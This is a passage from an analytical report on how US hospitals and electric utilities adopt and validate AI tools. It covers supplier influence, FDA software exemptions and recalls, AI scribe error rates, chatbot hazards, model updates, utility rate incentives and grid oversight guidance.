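Among hospitals with generative AI, Epic's customers were 42 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to use tools from their record supplier, but no more likely to use a third party's. The same pattern holds for predictive AI. If Epic's customers were simply keener on technology, they should also be more likely to use third-party tools. This is good evidence that the supplier itself makes a difference, and it matches the prediction that customers of a shared supplier will adopt together.

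This is still not proof, because hospitals choose their supplier. Those that could afford Epic may also have better technical staff, which the survey doesn't measure. Researchers could get stronger evidence by following hospitals that switch to Epic and comparing them with similar hospitals that switch a few years later.

A hospital's record supplier explains less about its use of generative AI than about its use of predictive AI. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from a third party and 61% used tools from their record supplier. Hospitals mostly relied on the record supplier for tasks within the record, such as drafting replies to patients' messages, and on other companies for chatbots. Many generative tools need little structured patient data, so an outside company can sell them more easily. This may also be why the smallest rural hospitals lag significantly in predictive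 AI but not in generative AI.

System membership is associated with AI adoption because one head office can choose a tool for 20 hospitals. The survey then records 20 adoptions, though there was only one decision and no hospital copied another. Hospital finances have a clear but smaller association with adoption. The hospitals with the highest margins were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than the rest, and in the 2024 survey, hospitals with many Medicaid patients were slower to adopt generative AI.

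None of these surveys recorded what a hospital's neighbours or rivals used, so they cannot show how much hospitals imitate one another. Everson and colleagues suggest that "mimetic processes" probably helped speed adoption, but they did not measure them. Imitation may also explain part of the supplier's effect. A hospital may have chosen Epic years ago because respected hospitals had, and Epic's customers probably hear more about one another's projects than about those of other hospitals. Comparing Epic hospitals whose neighbours use a particular tool with Epic hospitals whose neighbours don't would help to separate imitation from the supplier's own influence.

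On present evidence, the record supplier and the hospital system explain more of the national pattern than imitation does. A hospital that receives a model through its record system may feel no pressure, and it skips the tests because nothing prompts it to run them.

Hospitals with easy access to AI models can still test them frequently. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 80% of Epic's customers had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, compared with 52% of other suppliers' customers. These figures are not adjusted for the fact that Epic's customers are more often large or part of a hospital system.

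### The steps that drop out

The clearest omission is independent testing before wide use. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years when the Michigan study appeared. The second version had been out for three and a half years before a large test at several health systems appeared.

Local testing and monitoring are inconsistent. For any given check, between a quarter and a half of the hospitals that use predictive AI cannot say they have done it on most of their models. A hospital may also skip its own analysis of intended use and accept the supplier's definition of the outcome, as many did with sepsis. The surveys don't cover whether hospitals introduce models in stages.

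Renewing approval after changes is harder than it looks, because tuning a model changes it. Once 95 organisations have each trained the second sepsis model on their own patients, they are running up to 95 different models, and the supplier's original test results do not apply exactly to any of them. Each model needs to be tested again after tuning, on patients whose records were not used to tune it.

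A hospital's record system could make some testing of AI models cheap, because the hospital needs no new equipment. It can run a model silently, without showing the scores to clinicians, and compare them with what happened to the patients. This test puts no patient at risk from a wrong alert, but it requires enough patients and someone to analyse the results.

A small hospital may have neither a grant nor a trained analyst to test a sepsis model, and even with both it would need several years of records to get a useful answer. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a year and 30 develop sepsis. If the model catches 18 of the 30, its true detection rate is probably between 42% and 78%, a range that includes both poor and good models. The University of Michigan had more than 2,500 cases, which would narrow the range to about two percentage points either side of the estimate. Ten similar hospitals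 that use the same model and settings could get a useful answer in a year by pooling their results, and their record supplier is well placed to organise this.

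## Exempt tools, staff use and software updates in hospitals

The FDA reviews medical devices, but US law does not count all clinical software as a device. Two tools can look alike on a doctor's screen even though the agency reviewed only one of them before it went on sale. AI also reaches patients through doctors' personal accounts and pilot programs that never formally end. A supplier may also replace the model inside a tool that a hospital already has.

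### Which software counts as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains how the agency applies the law's four tests. Software has to pass all of them to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from sensors or laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements.
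2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, a single test result or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. The tool passes the first test because a single blood result is not a pattern, and the second because doctors routinely discuss such facts. In the FDA's view, software that produces one specific output fails the third test. Since January 2026, however, the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.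 To meet the fourth test, the FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language what data the tool needs, how it works and how it performed in validation studies.

Small changes can put the same tool in a different category.

| Software | FDA's treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk tool as described | Device rules not enforced | One appropriate output, and time to check it |
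| Same tool, predicting trouble within 24 hours | Device | The doctor may have to act before checking |
| Same tool, adding genetic variants of unproven relevance | Device | Genetic sequences count as patterns |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Specific output for an urgent decision |

The FDA does not enforce its device rules for software that drafts a radiology summary from the radiologist's written findings. If the software works from the image itself, it is a device, even if it produces the same summary.

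Critics of the 2022 version of the guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions that were not in the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). As Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted, the FDA issued the new version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The next day the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. (The decision-support guidance, which the FDA reissued with a minor correction on January 29, still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's existing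 policies.)

The regulator plays no part in independently testing an exempt tool or re-approving it after changes. The developer also decides whether its own product is exempt, so it may be the only one that checks the hazard analysis. The law relies on the doctor instead. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, and warns that it gets worse when a decision is urgent. But in a busy clinic, a doctor may spend only a few seconds even on a decision that could wait until next week.

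### Clearance by similarity, and early recalls

Nearly all AI tools that do count as devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on comparison with an earlier device. That device may have been cleared the same way, so a new tool can be several comparisons away from any device tested on patients.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), and 109 of these recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall does not always remove a product from use, because the maker may only have to correct it.

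Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4%) happened within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Such early recalls suggest that ordinary use exposed faults that better testing might have found before sale. However, 96.6% of devices went a year without a recall, and 91.8% went five years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on existing records and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective testing or letting clearances lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Their averages support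 testing, but do not show that prospective trials prevent more recalls than tests on existing records. The study relied on public summaries, so a few makers may have run tests that they did not report.

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. Clinical validation was missing for 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 77.7% of those from established publicly traded companies and 96.9% of those from smaller publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues thought investors' pressure for faster launches might be responsible and called for more research.

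Listed companies' devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, even after adjustment for missing validation. But the study did not measure investor pressure or how quickly each company launched its products. Listed companies may sell more units, which gives users more chances to discover a fault. Many also make scanners and other machines that can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards. Large companies may also collect complaints more thoroughly, just as better-led hospital units recorded more drug errors. The figures for private companies rest on only about 15 recalls. A better test of the investor explanation would follow companies before and after they list their shares, alongside similar ones that stay private.

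### Ambient documentation

The examples in the FDA's guidance do not include ambient documentation software, often called an ambient scribe. Hospitals buy scribes to reduce doctors' paperwork, and the 2016 law also excludes administrative software and many functions of electronic records. But the next doctor may choose a drug based on the scribe's note.

By June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic's record system (62.6%) had adopted an AI scribe, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*. The researchers counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, so some hospitals may have been counted before any doctor there used it. Three products made up more than 80% of the installations.

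Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024 for *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. All of them were at least developing or piloting ambient notes, which was true of none of the other 36 AI uses in the survey. Only six (14%) had fully deployed the software.

Researchers have mainly tested whether scribes save time and reduce strain. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 238 doctors received one of two products or carried on as usual for two months. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both groups given scribes reported somewhat less burnout, although they used them in only about a third of visits. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked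 to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a smaller trial in which 66 practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes and felt less exhausted.

The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, covers 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, of whom 1,809 had access to an AI scribe. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care and about one extra visit per clinician every two weeks, but no significant change in work outside scheduled hours. Most of the clinicians with access had chosen to have the scribe, so they may have been the ones who expected to gain most from it.

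Reported drops in burnout are larger in studies without a comparison group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that fall may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, judged the evidence limited, partly because most of it concerns two commercial products and partly because the tools might bring no benefit in a new setting.

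Fewer studies measure what AI scribes get wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

| Problem | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
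| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Any error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. A rate of 5.3% is about one draft in 19, well above the one in 50 assumed in the earlier example of doctors who begin to skim. The true rate of omissions may be higher, because the doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could have forgotten what was missing.

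Of the 960 notes for which the supplier could provide figures, the doctors left 14.9% unedited. Most of those notes were probably fine, since the doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the supplier's figure doesn't separate drafts that doctors read and found correct from drafts they didn't read.

Some errors are hard to notice because the note is plausible. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one mock visit, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and one scribe recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

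Patients who need an interpreter face an additional risk, because AI scribes can copy the interpreter's errors into the notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged visits containing 20 interpreter errors, and two scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into the notes. When the interpreter had misreported the patient's words, the rates rose to 80% and 100%, probably because the scribes relied on the interpreter's English for what the patient said but could hear the clinician's English directly. The clinician hears the same mistranslation and so may be unable to catch the error either.

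English patients have had similar problems. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported findings by the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England. Clinicians in England were using 27 different scribes, none of which was regulated as a medical device.

A hospital that buys an AI scribe as office software is likely to skip the hazard analysis, and no regulator requires an independent test of accuracy. Monitoring often leaves out differences between groups of patients. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, only 17% of health systems always checked for these differences, while 74% always measured how much staff used their AI tools.

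### Public chatbots and medical search tools

A doctor who asks a public chatbot about a patient may be using AI that the hospital has never considered. ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that the chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for health care. When ECRI asked one whether staff could place the return electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, the chatbot wrongly approved the position, which could cause burns.

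ECRI tested only general chatbots, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. It left out products designed for health, such as OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. Its one example of a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how reliable those products are, and isn't enough to calculate an error rate even for a general chatbot.

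It is also unclear how many staff use chatbots without permission. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety leaders, 31% had encountered chatbots or similar clinical assistants, but that figure includes tools their organisations had approved.

Doctors have always looked things up without asking a committee, and a chatbot may be more useful than an old textbook. But a mistake in a textbook is likely to be reported because every reader sees it, while a chatbot can give two doctors different answers to the same question. Those answers may not appear in the patient's record, in which case an investigator looking into harm caused by the advice will see only the doctor's decision.

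Staff who use unapproved tools can skip all six validation steps, apart from any checking the doctor does. A ban might push staff to use their own phones, where the hospital can see even less. If the hospital provided an approved tool and logged its answers, it could at least monitor use.

### Pilots that become permanent

A pilot should serve as the fourth validation step, staged introduction, but it can do so only if someone decides in advance what result would stop the rollout. When UCLA ran its trial of two AI scribes, it already expected to begin introducing one across its health system in spring 2025, a few months after the trial ended. The trial could still help UCLA choose a product.

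The Davis pilot began with 31 doctors in July 2024. By August 2025, at least 342 clinicians there had access to a scribe, according to figures that Rotenstein and colleagues collected. Davis had designed its review to check safety before wide use, which is more than many hospitals do. But outsiders could not read the error rates until April 2026, and many other hospitals would have bought scribes by then.

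Even a careful pilot can be too small to reveal rare errors. Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts and received 356 ratings instead of 620, despite repeated reminders. If a scribe wrote a potentially fatal dose in one note in 1,000, a sample of 356 notes would have a 70% chance of containing no such error. A health system that drafts a million notes a year would get about 1,000 such errors annually. Volunteers may also read drafts more attentively than the colleagues who join later.

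A hospital that just keeps expanding a pilot skips the hazard analysis and local testing for each new department, where conditions may differ. Emergency doctors, for example, work in more noise than the family doctors who made up much of the Davis group.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave hospitals a much better reason to use AI before testing it. In spring 2020, dozens of hospitals began using Epic's deterioration model to predict which COVID-19 patients would get worse, although Epic had trained it on patients from before the pandemic. A University of Michigan team then tested the model on 392 COVID-19 patients and found an AUC of 0.79, about the same as for other patients. The same hospital was also monitoring its sepsis model, and switched it off that April because the change in patients was causing spurious alerts.

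Other pandemic models fared worse. In 2021 a team led by Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge reviewed 62 papers on models that read chest X-rays and scans of COVID-19 patients, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Meanwhile, the FDA had let makers of imaging systems modify some products without new clearance if the changes did not create undue risk. These exceptions ended in 2023. In the emergency, hospitals mostly skipped staged introduction and local testing before use. The Michigan results suggest that they could make up for some of this by testing within weeks.

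### When the supplier changes the model

A significant change to an FDA-cleared device needs a new 510(k), but the supplier of a scribe or chatbot outside the device rules can change the model without asking the FDA. Hospitals may not find out unless their contracts require notice. Such a change skips the sixth validation step and makes earlier local testing out of date, because the hospital tested the old model.

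There is little evidence on how often such changes cause harm. The recall study excluded software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. Consultant360 reports that researchers saw no drift in the scribe's performance during the 24-week trial of 66 practitioners, which is reassuring, but only about that product and period. An update may well improve a scribe, but it still makes published trials out of date. The UCLA results, for example, describe software from the winter of 2024–25.

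Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes doctors edit heavily and how many they leave alone. The supplier can calculate this automatically, but the result can be hard to interpret. If the share of unedited notes rises from 15% to 30% after an update, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

A hospital could tell the difference by running the same set of recorded mock visits through the scribe after each update, since doctors' habits would not affect the result. Suppose 10 of 200 test notes contained a serious error before an update and 24 did afterwards. That increase is too large to put down to chance, and the hospital could go back to typed notes until the supplier fixed the problem. The test would miss smaller changes, such as a rise from 10 faulty notes to 12.

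### Remedies and how far they reach

In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that applies to AI tools whether or not the FDA regulates them, so it can cover scribes and even chatbots. It asks hospitals to set up governance, assess risks, test tools locally, monitor them and report safety events. Hospitals that followed it would restore most of the missing steps. But the guidance was voluntary when it came out, so a hospital could ignore it and keep its accreditation.

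For devices, the FDA can approve future changes in advance. Congress authorised this in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on patients. For example, a company might plan to retrain a model that finds fractures in X-rays on images from new scanners, provided it still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. If the FDA approved the plan and the retrained model passed the test, the company could release it without a new 510(k) submission. The plan could not cover a new use, such as detecting cancer.

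Such a plan replaces a long review, like the two-year one for Alaris, with tests that the FDA has agreed to beforehand. But it is optional for makers and does not cover exempt software. Hospitals would still need to repeat their local tests.

Shared error reporting has the widest reach. ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In 2026 it expanded the network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. A nurse could report an AI scribe that confuses two drugs, even though the FDA has never reviewed the tool.

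ECRI's survey suggests that many AI errors go unrecorded. Of the 124 respondents, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. The other 35% were unsure, even though their job is to know about such errors. Nine percent of all respondents, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialised to give a national rate.

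Reporting to ECRI is voluntary, and the AI part of the network is too new to have a track record. To work out how often a tool fails, investigators would also need to know how often clinicians use it. Ten reports about one AI scribe and two about another may mean only that the first has five times as many users. Suppliers could provide usage figures, along with the version of the model running on the day of each error, so that investigators could tell whether an update had caused it.

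## AI adoption in electric utilities, where rivalry is weak

Most American homes and businesses have only one company that can deliver their electricity. Some states let customers choose who sells them power, but one utility still owns the local wires. A utility that falls behind in AI therefore keeps its customers, unlike a hospital, which may lose patients to the hospital across town. The European firms that planned to spend more on AI after hearing about their competitors could also lose business to them. If fear of losing customers explained most AI adoption, utilities would have little reason to hurry.

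Electric utilities have adopted AI even though they face little rivalry. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for customer service and inspections, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of trees and brush near its lines. Adoption therefore doesn't require rivalry. It is harder to tell whether rivalry speeds adoption up, because there seems to be no yearly national survey of utilities that would allow a comparison with hospitals.

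### How a utility earns money, or loses it, on AI

A state commission sets an investor-owned utility's rates so that its expected yearly revenue covers

operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base).

The rate base is the money the utility has invested in equipment and not yet recovered from customers. Operating costs, such as wages and most software subscriptions, earn no return.

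Suppose a utility wants AI to inspect its power lines. It could subscribe to a cloud service for $2 million a year, which customers would repay with no profit to shareholders. Or it could buy $10 million of cameras, servers and software and write them off over ten years. If shareholders supply half the money and the commission allows them a 9.7% return, they earn $485,000 in the first year and about $2.7 million over the ten years. Economists have argued since the 1960s that letting shareholders profit only from capital spending tempts utilities to prefer it, although attempts to measure the effect have given mixed results. In 2016 the national association of state regulators urged its members to consider treating cloud contracts more like equipment.

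The purchase is less tempting than it looks, because shareholders could have invested the money elsewhere. If a similar investment would have earned 8%, the purchase earns them only about $470,000 more over ten years. If the commission disallows the whole purchase as imprudent, they lose up to $10 million. On these figures, ignoring tax and the timing of payments, the purchase is worse for them on average than the alternative if the chance of full disallowance exceeds about 4.5%.

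Full disallowance is rare. Commissions usually ask whether the decision was reasonable given what managers knew at the time, so a project can fail without being imprudent. But this test encourages utilities to copy one another, because a manager who can point to ten other utilities with the same product has a better defence than one who bought something new. After a wildfire, a utility without cameras that its neighbours had installed may have to explain why. Fear of blame can therefore partly replace fear of rivals as a reason to adopt AI. A documented local evaluation would also help the manager's defence, so the prudence test gives utilities a reason to validate products too.

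Utilities can also profit from cutting costs, because their rates usually stay fixed for a few years between reviews. If the $2 million subscription replaces $3 million of helicopter patrols, the utility keeps the $1 million annual saving until the commission resets its rates. The rules therefore favour owned equipment, products with a track record and tools that cut costs quickly. They give shareholders little reward for an unproven tool that might prevent a rare disaster.

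Public and cooperative utilities have no shareholders, so none of this explains why they adopt AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, describes how Dairyland Power Cooperative built its own generative AI system, VoltWrite, and now sells it as a service to other rural cooperatives. According to the paper, small utilities can seldom afford to experiment and can seldom persuade a supplier to change a product, but they adopt AI despite the risks because they don't want to miss gains in efficiency.

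### Data centres as customers

Data centre developers can choose among regions, and one large site may use as much electricity as a city. Connecting it requires new lines and substations, which are added to the rate base. With the same allowed return and share of equity as before, $100 million of new equipment would earn shareholders $4.85 million in its first year. Even utilities that cannot lose their existing customers can therefore compete for new ones, mainly by connecting them sooner.

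Several AI projects aim at this. National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large customers in New York. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). Before a utility connects a big customer, engineers simulate the grid with that customer connected and various lines out of service. A neural network can approximate these simulations much faster than the usual software, so engineers can use it to pick out the worst cases and run the full simulation only on those. This is safe if the network rarely misses a bad case. Engineers can check that by running the full simulation on a random sample of the cases they skipped, though a developer waiting for a connection has no reason to ask them to.

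Data centres also create a real need for better tools. Stewart and colleagues point out that traditional forecasts predict data centres' electricity use poorly because it depends on computing work rather than the weather or the time of day. This makes it hard to tell whether utilities adopt AI because they need it or because they are under pressure. Researchers could compare utilities that expect growth from data centres with those that expect similar growth from factories, but nobody seems to have done so. The projects above suggest that developers want speed, not that they insist on AI.

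### How practice travels from one utility to another

Utilities that don't compete lose little by telling one another what went wrong. In the earlier model of 11 hospitals, sharing evidence led to far fewer wrong decisions than copying choices did. Utilities have unusually good institutions for sharing evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research consortium that utilities fund, invites members twice a year to "exchange information and experiences with your industry peers" (EPRI, 2026). CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group on AI in grid operation from 2022 to 2024. Grid operators from several countries compared their uses of AI in ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024). Control-room staff also meet at conferences, and NERC's *Agenda MSA Conference 2024* (2024) lists a 40-minute talk on AI in real-time operations.

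Some of the information the industry shares about AI is cautious. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., set out five needs and four lessons from its own trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and warned that the technology's potential would not be realized overnight. But engineers at industry meetings also learn what a modern utility is expected to do, which is normative pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. EPRI's director for AI, Jeremy Renshaw, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI five years ago are now using it in innovative projects. EPRI develops AI tools itself, so it is not a neutral judge of whether those executives were right to change their minds.

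The national laboratories have a similar double role. Stewart and colleagues write about winning an AI race with China, and in the same passage warn that early adopters will suffer from poor implementations and immature models, possibly through reduced safety or reliability. The Energy Department also funds adoption through its Genesis Mission, which includes AI to help manage the grid and support operators in real time, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

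Consultants push utilities harder to adopt AI. In *Leading the agentic grid transformation*, an article the consultancy West Monroe paid Utility Dive to publish, Simon (2026) presents the firm's case for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Such articles are good evidence that utilities are under pressure to adopt AI, but not that it works. Another sponsored article, *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), acknowledges that nuclear utilities have had mixed results. Advertisers have little reason to invent disappointing results, though those offering a remedy benefit from mentioning them.

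### What utilities use AI for

The harm that a mistake could do rises sharply between a billing enquiry and an automatic switch.

| Use | Deployment or trial | Possible result of a mistake | Public evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Consolidated Edison | Wrong advice, or a badly handled hazard report | Company statements |
| Forecasting | ERCOT; Santee Cooper with Google | Too little generation ready | Actual demand, hour by hour |
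| Inspection | New York Power Authority; Austin Energy's fire-detection cameras | Missed damage or a missed fire | Mostly announcements |
| Alarm triage | EPRI's aLLarMa | An operator overlooks an urgent alarm | Demonstrations |
| Control-room advice | California grid operator's pilot | An operator takes the wrong action | No published error rate found |
| Automatic control | Entergy Louisiana | Customers lose power needlessly | A count of prevented outages |

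Forecasting is the oldest of these uses and the easiest to validate. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that predicts demand, wind and sunshine from weather and past data. A utility can run a new model beside the old one for a year and compare both with what happened in each of the 8,760 hours. Performance on extreme days is harder to test, because ten years of records may hold only one once-in-a-decade freeze, and a model that is slightly better on ordinary days could be much worse during that freeze.

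Inspection models are harder to check, because a utility doesn't learn about damage the model missed unless a person looks at the same poles. The stakes depend on how the utility responds to a model's warning. If a model flags a possible crack, someone can climb up and look. In California, according to Stewart and colleagues, a warning of high fire risk can lead a utility to cut power to a line, so a false alarm can leave people without electricity, perhaps including some who depend on medical equipment at home.

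Entergy Louisiana has the best-known claim of success. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues relay a report that it prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes without power, about 90 minutes per outage. Such figures are hard to verify because nobody can observe an outage that did not happen. If a utility replaced 536 transformers flagged by a model and counted each as a prevented outage, but a quarter of them would have lasted for years, the true figure would be 402. Engineers could reduce this uncertainty by examining the old transformers.

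According to the same account, the system automatically reroutes power around faults. Utilities have long done this with fixed rules, so the total may include outages that were shortened without a learned model. Stewart and colleagues add that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous control by AI.

### Assistants in the control room

Grid operators must sort through many alarms during a storm. EPRI's aLLarMa lets them ask about alarms in plain English, and a large language model (a generative model trained on text) explains the results. EPRI says the tool helps operators find critical alarms faster and eliminates hallucinations (invented facts) by keeping the grid data separate from the language model. That design may well prevent invented readings, but the model could still misinterpret a question or omit an important alarm from its explanation.

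A utility could measure such omissions by running the assistant on alarms from past storms. If experts considered 200 alarms from 40 storms urgent, and the assistant's summaries left out 10 of them, operators who relied on the summaries would have missed 5% of the urgent alarms. EPRI's March 2026 presentation shows demonstrations but includes no such results.

The California Independent System Operator is testing Genie, an AI assistant from the software company OATI that is meant to help grid operators read outage reports faster. The operators read many reports about equipment that is out of service or soon will be, often under time pressure, and work out what each means for the grid.

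eGridGPT, a research design from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), would use generative AI to support operators' decisions. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the same laboratory, now called NLR, borrows principles from research on high-reliability organisations, such as deferring to whoever knows most and being reluctant to simplify. These principles are harder to apply to an AI summary, because its purpose is to simplify. Stewart and colleagues describe a technical safeguard in which a conventional physics calculation checks any action that a neural network proposes. The check can reject an action that would overload a line, but it can't supply a better one.

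### Document search at a nuclear plant

In November 2024 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) announced what it called the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon in California, as Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reported. The tool, Neutron Enterprise, comes from the start-up Atomic Canyon and runs on eight Nvidia processors at the site. For now it only helps workers search the plant's enormous collection of technical documents, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

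The companies promised large savings in time and money. They don't appear to have published how often the tool misses a relevant document. PG&E could measure this by collecting, say, 300 questions whose relevant documents its engineers already know, and counting how many of those documents the tool misses.

The federal rule on nuclear changes, 10 CFR 50.59, applies when an operator alters the plant or its procedures. A search tool does neither, so a plant can start using one without the analysis that a new pump would need. Suppose an engineer plans to replace a valve and asks the tool for every calculation that depends on it. The tool finds nine of the ten, missing one that limits how slowly the valve may close. The engineer then carefully carries out the required review of the new valve, but without that calculation. A tired engineer using a paper index could make the same mistake, and an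 AI search may well find more than the old system did, but the plant would need test results for both to know.

Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct part in building and running nuclear plants. That would change its intended use, so the first validation step would have to start again. In 2024 the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI that consider both how independently a system acts and how much harm its failure could do. A search tool has little independence, but the harm it could do depends on how engineers use its answers.

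### What the grid's rules and guidance ask

Stewart and colleagues note that no widespread regulation covers the use of AI in the electricity industry. The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) still apply to operators' AI-assisted decisions. Certified operators must keep the high-voltage grid within its limits, whatever a tool recommends. These standards mostly don't cover local distribution lines, where Entergy's system works and which state commissions regulate.

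NERC's 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, is advice that utilities can ignore without penalty. It treats AI as an aid to operators, who remain responsible for decisions. It recommends that utilities pay attention to data quality, test AI tools and train operators in the tools' limits, and it warns against trusting the tools too much. Later guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners covers industrial control more generally. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills summarises its four principles for a power-industry audience. The principles are that owners should understand AI, consider whether a particular use needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

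This guidance covers most of the six validation steps, but it is voluntary. NERC is moving faster on AI's electricity demand. It plans to file requirements for large computing loads with federal regulators by the end of 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*.

Cybersecurity rules are the main limit on AI in control rooms. NERC's standards protect computers whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. For the more important of these systems, a utility must control physical and network access to the equipment and record changes to its software. It can hardly do this in a cloud company's data centre, where work moves among thousands of shared machines, so utilities keep their main control systems on their own premises. In 2026 the federal energy commission approved 11 revised standards that let utilities use virtualisation, in which one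 physical computer does the work of several. This removes one technical obstacle, but utilities still have no settled way to prove that a cloud company complies.

EPRI has designed aLLarMa to run on a utility's own server or even a laptop, without an internet connection. A supplier can't replace a model on an isolated machine without the utility's help, so the utility can repeat its tests before each update. A hospital with a cloud-based scribe, by contrast, may not know that anything has changed. However, local models may be less capable than the newest cloud ones, and a model that meets every security requirement can still recommend opening the wrong switch, because security checks don't measure whether advice is right.

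### When office software starts to guide operations

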